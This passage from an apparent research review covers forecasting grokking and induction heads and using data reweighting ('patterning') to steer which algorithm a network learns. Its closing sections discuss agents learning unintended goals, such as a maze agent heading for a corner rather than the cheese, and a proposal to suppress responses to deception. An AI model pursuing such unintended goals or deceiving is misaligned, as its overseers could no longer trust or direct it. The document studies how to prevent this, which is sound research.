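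Larger networks both memorize and generalize faster, but size speeds up memorization more. Half of the table modulo 113 contains 6,328 answers, or about 43,000 bits. By one of the paper's fitted curves, a network with 110,000 weights needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorize that many random answers, and one with 550,000 weights needs about 37. The same increase in size makes generalization only about six times faster. Memorization and generalization therefore take equally long at some network size, and grokking is predicted to start there.

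The ranking of the ten primes by crossing was almost perfect, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing also predicted the start of grokking better than storage capacity alone did, because many networks with enough room to memorize the table still generalized immediately. But consistent grokking typically began with 32% fewer weights than at the crossing. This gap varied with the training settings, so each setting needs its own correction. Tests with different depths and starting weight sizes were inconclusive.

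Song and Ye then extrapolated their curves to larger primes and predicted that the range of network sizes that consistently grok would narrow and disappear at a prime of about 168, beyond which generalization would always come first. Some network sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none that they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. The three primes where the prediction failed are within its 95% interval of 149 to 193.

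This method predicts whether memorization comes first, but it can't predict whether a network will find the general rule at all, because measuring the generalization time requires training networks until they generalize. Using the method to forecast search would require networks that had already learned to search, although curves fitted to small problems might then extend to larger ones.

### Identical training data, different outcomes

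Repeated runs can overturn a clear result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) describes three findings that disappeared under closer testing. They came from a transformer with only 11,856 weights, trained on sums and products modulo small numbers.

Changing the number of processor threads or moving from a CPU to a GPU doesn't affect the intended calculation, but it changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When Ootani compared pairs of runs, these changes made little difference to how many grokked. In 300 pairs, 74 runs grokked with one thread and 81 with four. In 100 pairs, 86 grokked on the CPU and 85 on the GPU. Earlier results had suggested much larger effects, with the share of runs that grokked falling from 95% to 55% when the number of threads changed and from 95% to 45% on a GPU.

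The third finding, that the network seemed unable to learn (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, came from ten runs that trained on only about 8% of the possible cases. All ten failed, but the same network learned the task when it trained on 40%.

The overall rates hardly changed, but many individual runs did. Changing the number of threads reversed the outcome of 49 of the 300 pairs, and changing the device reversed 19 of 100. In one pair, accuracy on unseen cases fell from 80% to zero. The two runs in each pair had the same data, batch order and starting weights, so knowing all three wouldn't have been enough to predict the outcome. Near a threshold, a forecast can therefore give only a probability. Ootani leaves open whether rounding matters this much in large networks.

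Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how random variation can make gradual progress look sudden. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random starting points for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Once networks were large enough to succeed at all, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably see a sudden threshold, and could place that threshold well above the smallest size that can learn the task.

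Another experiment varied the training data. Transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "The unicorn that can swim does move" becomes "Does the unicorn that can swim move?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. A shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Can the unicorn that swim does move?" All the questions in the training data fit both rules, but some of the other training sentences had a structure that encouraged the correct one.

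When these sentences made up 10% of the other sentences, average accuracy on test questions rose from near zero to about 80%. Individual networks scored either zero or 80–100%. A larger share made networks more likely to learn the correct rule, but even at 100%, some of the 80 networks learned the shortcut.

Estimating such odds takes dozens of runs. That is affordable for small networks, but developers can't train their largest models dozens of times.

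### Does the metric create the jump?

Some sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear only in larger language models. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. A steady rise in p then looks much more abrupt when only complete answers count:

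| Each token right | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |

With a test of 1,000 questions, the first two models would probably both score about zero on the longer answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models were already better than chance.

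Other researchers accept only part of this. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, computer scientist Tianshi Li points out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic says that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics.

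Later evidence supports Tamkin. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. The same happened when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those where performance still jumps when the metric changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped at the same time during training. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

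The choice of metric probably explains many jumps in published scores, but not all of them. A smoother metric also wouldn't be enough to forecast search, because a chess network's probability of choosing the right move could rise steadily as its rules of thumb improve, without any look-ahead. In modular addition, by contrast, the general circuit formed while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Researchers have to look inside the network to forecast such changes.

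### Early warning signs when the circuit is known

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on, as an early sign of the whole induction circuit. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings on one artificial language. The models learned to copy repeated text at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

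The previous-token head appeared a median of 975 steps before the network learned to copy, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Networks in which the head appeared sooner also learned to copy sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The step at which the training loss crossed a threshold predicted this order equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

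Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. The predicted interval contained the actual time in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a new language. However, the gap between the warning and copying more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate. A proportional rule, which predicts that copying will appear at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, handled such changes better. If the previous-token head forms at step 5,000, this rule forecasts copying at step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs of a further test.

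The warning sign can also appear when the ability never develops. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, then trained ten networks in conditions where induction heads couldn't form. The previous-token head appeared in all ten. Howe eliminated these false alarms by counting the head as a warning only if copying improved slightly at the same time.

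In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) used a similar warning sign in public language models, fitting a formula to five models and then predicting when induction would appear in six others, with a median error of 5%. The theory behind the formula relies on an assumption about gradient descent that Dong hasn't proved for transformers, but the error was measured directly.

Dong also mixed different amounts of repeated text into ordinary training data. The ability appeared in all 10 runs above a minimum concentration and in none of the 12 below it. Networks that had trained too long without the repeated text could no longer learn the ability from the same mixture, even though their loss kept falling. Forecasting the ability would therefore require knowing the order of the data as well as their content.

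### Early warning signs when the circuit is unknown

General warning signs don't require knowledge of the circuit, but they are much less reliable. *ILDR* (2026) points out that the weights usually shrink only when a network generalizes or afterwards, and that measures of the weights' complexity also give little warning. It proposes measuring how clearly the network's internal activity separates different classes of input.

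Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of two training updates matters. Xu updates the network on batch A and then batch B, and separately, from the same starting weights, on B and then A. The distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the sizes of the updates, shows how strongly one update changes the effect of the other.

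This measure rose before the networks generalized on modular arithmetic, bracket sequences and SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. On SCAN, it rose beforehand in 11 of the 12 runs that generalized. Suppressing the part of each update linked to this rise delayed or prevented generalization, so the measure seems to track something that matters for learning.

However, the warning is a poor guide to when the network will generalize. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the measure crossed its threshold at step 1,500, but one network generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu found a formula that relates the length of the warning to the time of generalization, but it fits runs whose outcome is already known.

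False alarms are another problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the earlier paper on this measure, reported that it grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized. Xu's alarm requires only a tenfold increase, plus a minimum absolute value. Howe tried a different general measure that seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but in a new test it gave false alarms on networks that couldn't generalize. It had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of grokking.

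Even a reliable general warning would show only that some change was coming, not whether the network was about to start searching or learn a better shortcut.

### What is missing for search and for goals

Search in graph problems meets more of the four needs than goals do:

| Need | Search in graph problems | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of diversity | Lookahead or diameter | Share of cases that separate two goals, if both are known |
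| List of solutions | Partial | Complete only in very small environments |
| Law for the threshold | Missing | Missing |
| Test for the mechanism | Works on trained networks | Mostly limited to behavior |

For graphs, the main obstacle to forecasting is that no known law predicts from the training data whether a network will learn to search. The 3^L limit only describes how far a network can follow links. Saparov and colleagues compared a few fixed kinds of graphs, so their results don't show how many hard problems the training data must contain.

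Researchers could look for such a law now by varying the share of problems with a large lookahead, training many networks at each share, and using circuit tracing to count how many learned to search. They could fit a curve to the results on small graphs, use it to predict how likely networks are to learn to search on larger graphs, and record the prediction before training those networks. Comparing the prediction with the results would show whether the pattern holds beyond the graphs used to find it.

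Forecasting is harder for games because there is no accepted measure of how much a set of Sokoban levels or chess positions rewards looking ahead, and nobody has a complete list of the rules of thumb a network could use instead. Bush and colleagues used probes to read a Sokoban network's plans during training, which might provide a useful warning sign, but they didn't test whether the readings predict later planning in new runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a clean circuit for modular addition doesn't imply an equally clean one for planning.

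The share of CoinRun training levels where "get the coin" and "go right" lead to different behavior is the best available measure for forecasting goals. But researchers can count those levels only after they have thought of both goals. An agent could also learn to pursue anything else that accompanied the reward in training, and nobody can list all the possibilities in an environment richer than the small grid world.

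A law predicting when goals emerge is even further away. Hubinger and colleagues argue that more varied tasks should lead to more internal optimization, but nobody has measured the quantities in their formula for a real network. A threshold for search also wouldn't tell us when goals emerge, since the two can occur separately.

Researchers also lack a good test for whether a network has formed a goal. The comparison of "agent" and "device" explanations uses only behavior, and attempts to change the Sokoban network's choice of target by intervening on its internals mostly failed. Without a better test, nobody could tell whether a forecast of goal-directed computation had come true.

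Forecasts of AI progress mostly extrapolate how performance, such as test scores or the length of tasks that models can complete, has changed with time or computing power, so they don't fill these gaps. Such a forecast could correctly predict that a model will solve harder planning problems next year without showing whether it will do so by searching, by following better rules of thumb, or both.

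## Can data curation choose which algorithm a network learns?

Data curation can influence which algorithm a small network learns when the possible solutions are known, although it usually changes the odds rather than guaranteeing the result. In earlier experiments, researchers chose the data by hand. They matched examples to questions to make in-context learning last, left out graphs that were beyond a network's capacity, and varied a coin's position to change an agent's apparent goal. Each time, they first had to work out what was wrong with the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead calculate which examples should count for more or less in training. They start from the computation they want and work out which data would produce it, the reverse of interpretability research, which starts from a trained network and tries to explain what it computes.

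### Measuring the effect of each example

The method takes a trained network and samples many slightly different versions of its weights that still fit the data well. The versions differ in how well they predict each training example, and also in any internal property a researcher might measure. If the versions that predict an example well also tend to score high on the property, giving that example more weight in training should raise the property. Wang and Murfet call the strength of this effect susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence:

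susceptibility = −covariance(property, loss on the example − average loss)

Suppose the property has values of 1, 2 and 3 in three versions of the network, and their losses on one example are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 above their average losses. The covariance is about −0.067. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance, about +0.067, so more weight on this example should raise the property. Researchers can estimate the susceptibility for every example without retraining the network each time.

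When two algorithms fit the data equally well, the most important property is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a solution's weights have to be set. The nearby weights whose loss is at most a small amount above the network's own form a region, and halving that amount divides the region's volume by 2^λ. If the loss rises with u² + v², where u and v are two weights, the region is a disc whose area halves, so λ = 1. If the loss rises with (u + v)² instead, a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so the region is a long strip. Its width shrinks only by a factor of √2, so λ = ½.

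Researchers used a Bayesian theorem about this kind of complexity to explain transience in regression. If two solutions have the same loss, n training examples favor the one with the lower λ by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one. However, the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that gradient descent's having the same preference is only a hypothesis.

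### Solving for the data

The susceptibilities form a table χ with a row for each property and a column for each example. If dh is a small change in the examples' weights, the properties change by dμ = χ·dh. To find the data for a wanted change, Wang and Murfet reverse this equation:

dh = χ†·dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of the table. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many reweightings would have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes.

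Suppose rules A and B both fit the data. Adding one unit of weight to the first example raises λ by 3 for A and by 1 for B, while adding one unit to the second raises it by 1 for A and by 3 for B. To make A simpler by 1 and B more complex by 1, a curator can remove half a unit of weight from the first example and add half a unit to the second. This changes λ by −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 for A and by −0.5 + 1.5 = +1 for B, so training should then favor A.

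The equation is exact only for infinitely small changes. It also can't reach a target that none of the available examples affect.

### More or fewer induction heads

The first experiment used a language model with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward layers. Wang and Murfet measured how each token in a large sample of the training text affected each of the 16 heads, then looked for the main patterns in these measurements. The second strongest pattern separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence, such as "cat" the second time a text contains "the cat", from other tokens.

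They then multiplied the loss on the tokens that stood out most in this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weight. With a weight of 0, the tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. Induction heads almost completely failed to form in these models. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

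The direction of the effect isn't surprising, because a model gains little from learning to copy if copied tokens don't count. Aoyama and colleagues had also already shown that induction heads depend on how often and how reliably words repeat. The researchers' new contribution was to find the relevant tokens by measuring the model, although they still had to recognize which pattern belonged to the induction heads.

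The intervention also had side effects. On ordinary text, the model with normal weights had the lowest loss, and the one with a weight of 0 had the highest. Suppressing induction changed how the heads responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets.

### Two rules for brackets

The second experiment is a stricter test because it involves two complete algorithms. It uses a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which a transformer reads a string of up to 40 brackets and accepts or rejects it. Two rules fit all the training data:

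- **Equal-Count:** accept the string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nested:** accept it if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, there are never more closing than opening brackets.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. Only Equal-Count accepts `))((`, which has equal counts but isn't nested. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training and used them as an out-of-distribution test. The score is the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

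All 270 trained transformers were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, and most ended up close to either Nested or Equal-Count. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending partly on the random seed. Weight decay favored Nested in two-layer networks but Equal-Count in three-layer ones, so which rule counts as simpler depends on the network. A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed a third rule on the test strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have reached 99% accuracy on ordinary strings with this rule, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones.

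To find examples that would favor one rule, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of these networks. They then compared the three networks with the highest test scores and the three with the lowest. Two kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested:** a correct string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`. These strings should make Nested more complex.
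- **Almost equal:** a string whose counts differ by two and that has more closing than opening brackets for much of its length, such as `))()`. These strings should make Equal-Count more complex.

Both rules reject both kinds of new string, so these strings don't directly train the network to prefer the correct rule. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the added levels rewarded only one of the two strategies.

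Wang and Murfet made two new training sets by replacing some of the original incorrect strings with many strings of one kind. They trained 100 networks on each set and another 100 on the original data:

| Training data | Mean test score | Change in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| Many almost nested strings | 0.004 | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count |
| Many almost equal strings | 0.497 | Fell for both rules, most for Nested |

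With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal strings made Nested more common, but many networks still didn't learn it.

### The right result by the wrong route

Wang and Murfet chose the almost equal strings to make Equal-Count more complex, but λ fell for both rules. It fell further for Nested, so Equal-Count still became more complex relative to Nested, as they intended.

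The researchers suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that assumes infinitely small ones. They replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings for the almost nested set and removed 67,100 for the almost equal set. The two interventions may differ in strength simply because adding almost nested strings changes the data more. Only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with 3,700 that are almost equal.

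The experiment therefore provides stronger support for the link between complexity and the rule networks learn than for the equation. In both cases, the networks shifted toward the rule that had become relatively simpler, but the equation correctly predicted the change in complexity in only one of them. If the almost equal strings had lowered λ more for Equal-Count than for Nested, the same mistake would have favored the wrong rule.

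### A test on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. These models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, because people slightly favored such answers in the training data.

The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on three parts of a benchmark. Each pair had a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the Easy part of the benchmark, the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard part, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, and in the Normal part, the two answers match in style. The researchers then solved for weights on the pairs that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. About 5% of the pairs got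 negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

Over five training runs, average accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the Easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A simple reweighting by length did far worse. The same data weights also reduced the bias in related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model, which has a different design.

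As a side effect, accuracy on the Easy part fell by 44 percentage points for questions that a model should answer rather than refuse for safety reasons. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. A full answer is longer than a refusal, so a correction against length can also weaken the preference for answering. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each kind of question, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but its 10.2-point gain on the Hard part was smaller than the simpler target's. It also lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

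This experiment shows that patterning can work in a large model, but it doesn't show that patterning can choose which algorithm the model learns. The targets were benchmark scores, and the researchers didn't identify two competing mechanisms inside the model.

### Training on artificial data first

Training a network on artificial data before ordinary text is a cruder way to influence what it learns. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model with a billion weights on strings of many kinds of brackets, in which every bracket must be closed but pairs may cross, as in `([)]`. Counting the bracket strings, the model needed 33% fewer tokens (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion) to reach the same loss as one trained only on ordinary text.

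Training on strings that follow the bracket rule helped more than training on artificial data with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but without the rule. Random strings did harm, as did too much training on brackets. Performance on some kinds of grammar got worse even when the average improved.

Hu and colleagues also looked for lasting effects inside a smaller model. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on text and disabled the other half. The model did better than with a random half disabled, so it was still using the bracket heads for language. This shows that early data can determine which parts of a network it later uses, but it doesn't show which algorithm those parts carry out.

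The 33% saving comes from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested similar training on six languages, with three runs for each setup. For the smallest models, it compared 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). In 20 combinations, all three runs needed less text. In six, all three needed more, and in the other 22 the result depended on the run. The savings were most reliable in English, where all three runs needed less text in seven of eight combinations.

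Different kinds of artificial data teach different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), small transformers had to recall which symbol followed a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Training them first on nested brackets raised their accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols in the artificial data removed the benefit. Training first on deleting repeated symbols raised accuracy in sorting from 83% to 94% but lowered it in one form of addition from 76% to 45%.

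Jiang and colleagues isolated some of the benefits by transferring only some of the layers. Recall was 19% when they transferred the whole network from the deletion task, but 89% when they transferred only its attention layers and reset the rest. With small amounts of artificial data, larger models reached the same loss using 55% of the ordinary data for web text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics.

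*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on grids of cells that change according to their neighbors. Each sequence followed its own randomly generated rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence instead of memorizing it. Training on 164 million tokens of this data helped later language training more than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text did. Models with up to 3 billion weights then reached the same performance up to 1.6 times faster. Simpler rules worked best for code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. Gains in reasoning were modest. For example, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

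### Selecting video examples

Curating real data can also encourage a general way of learning. In *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce Chan and colleagues' findings about clusters, rare items and changing meanings. They trained models to describe a video clip after seeing 16 other clips with descriptions. Half of these examples showed the same action as the new clip and half showed the same object, but none showed both. For a clip of someone cutting a carrot, for instance, the examples might show people cutting bread and washing carrots.

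The models trained this way gave better descriptions as they saw more examples, even for rare combinations of action and object that they hadn't trained on. Yu and colleagues then removed each property in turn:

- **Clusters:** With randomly chosen examples in training, the descriptions stopped improving after about four examples.
- **Rare items:** With only the 100 most common combinations, the models learned much less from examples. With the top 500, they did only slightly worse than with all of them, and they did better when they saw no examples at all.
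- **Varied wording:** With standardized verbs and nouns, the models still learned from examples, but a little less well.

The second result resembles the tradeoff between in-context and in-weights learning in the image experiments. However, limiting the data to common combinations also reduced the number of distinct combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of task diversity. Yu and colleagues measured only the quality of the descriptions, which doesn't show whether the models learned from the examples in one way or several.

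### Could curation discourage search or an unwanted goal?

Wang and Murfet propose using patterning to prevent unwanted goals. They suggest that an agent may go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese because the corner rule is simpler, even if it earns slightly less reward. Researchers could look for levels that make the corner rule more complex without making the cheese rule more complex. In principle, they could also use patterning to discourage search, by comparing networks that search with networks that use a shortcut on the same problems. Wang and Murfet present these safety applications as prospects and do not report results for them.

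Curation could make a network less capable. The models without induction heads were the worst at predicting ordinary text, and a Sokoban network that can't plan would probably fail many levels. This didn't happen in the bracket experiment, because both rules fit the training data perfectly. Curation therefore sacrifices less capability when another solution works as well. That may often be true of two goals that lead to the same behavior in training, but it is less likely for search, which is most useful when no simple rule works. Proponents can also point to the reward model, where tracing the side effect to particular pairs led to a better target.

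If training still rewards what an unwanted circuit does, the network may build a substitute. Li and colleagues suggest that their bracket networks contain backup circuits. When they forced all attention heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, although behavior on the test strings often changed a lot. They also found attention heads that were common in networks following Nested but made those networks worse at it. Disabling these heads' attention patterns raised the test score, so suppressing the heads to discourage Nested could strengthen it.

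Wang and Murfet would address this by targeting the whole network's response to a pattern in the data instead of a single circuit. For example, they suggest requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception. In their induction experiment, the response to repeated text shrank to about a tenth across the attention heads, so no substitute seems to have formed. But these models were no longer trained to predict the repeated tokens, so there was little pressure to form one. A network still trained to win games or solve mazes would be under pressure to develop another way to look ahead.

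The method also requires a known target. In the bracket experiment, the researchers already had networks that followed each rule and a test to distinguish them. Nobody has these for most goals, and an agent might learn a goal that no one has thought of. Wang and Murfet agree that specifying the target is difficult, but think it may be easier than specifying good behavior through training data alone. A target could be a general constraint, such as requiring a network to compute the same way on two kinds of data. Researchers could also study cases of misbehavior and turn what they find into targets. That would help against known failures and others that look similar inside the network, but perhaps not against new kinds.

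Scale is the remaining obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about their effects, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. Patterning also requires measurements, which in the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

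Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow. Training a model ten times as large takes roughly 100 times as much computation, because developers also use more data, while measuring a fixed set of examples takes only ten times as much. The ratio would then fall from 500 to 50. But if researchers want a weight for every training example, as in the induction experiment, the computation for measuring them grows as fast as the computation for training, so the ratio doesn't fall. Wang and Murfet therefore suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only at critical moments. Another option is to reuse weights from a smaller model, since weights from one model in the reward-model experiments also worked in a model three times as large.

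Measurements that take less compute would still have to be accurate. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined a circuit for matching brackets in a language model with a billion weights. With standard settings, the sampling used to estimate λ changed individual weights by several times their size and altered the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the original network. When the samples were restricted enough to preserve the predictions, they contained almost no information from the data.

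Ji and colleagues directly measured how steeply the loss rises around each part of the network. During training, changes in this steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the model depended on that part. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, although two other measures reflected individual parts. A measurement used for patterning may therefore show that the model is changing without identifying the circuit that researchers want to promote or suppress.
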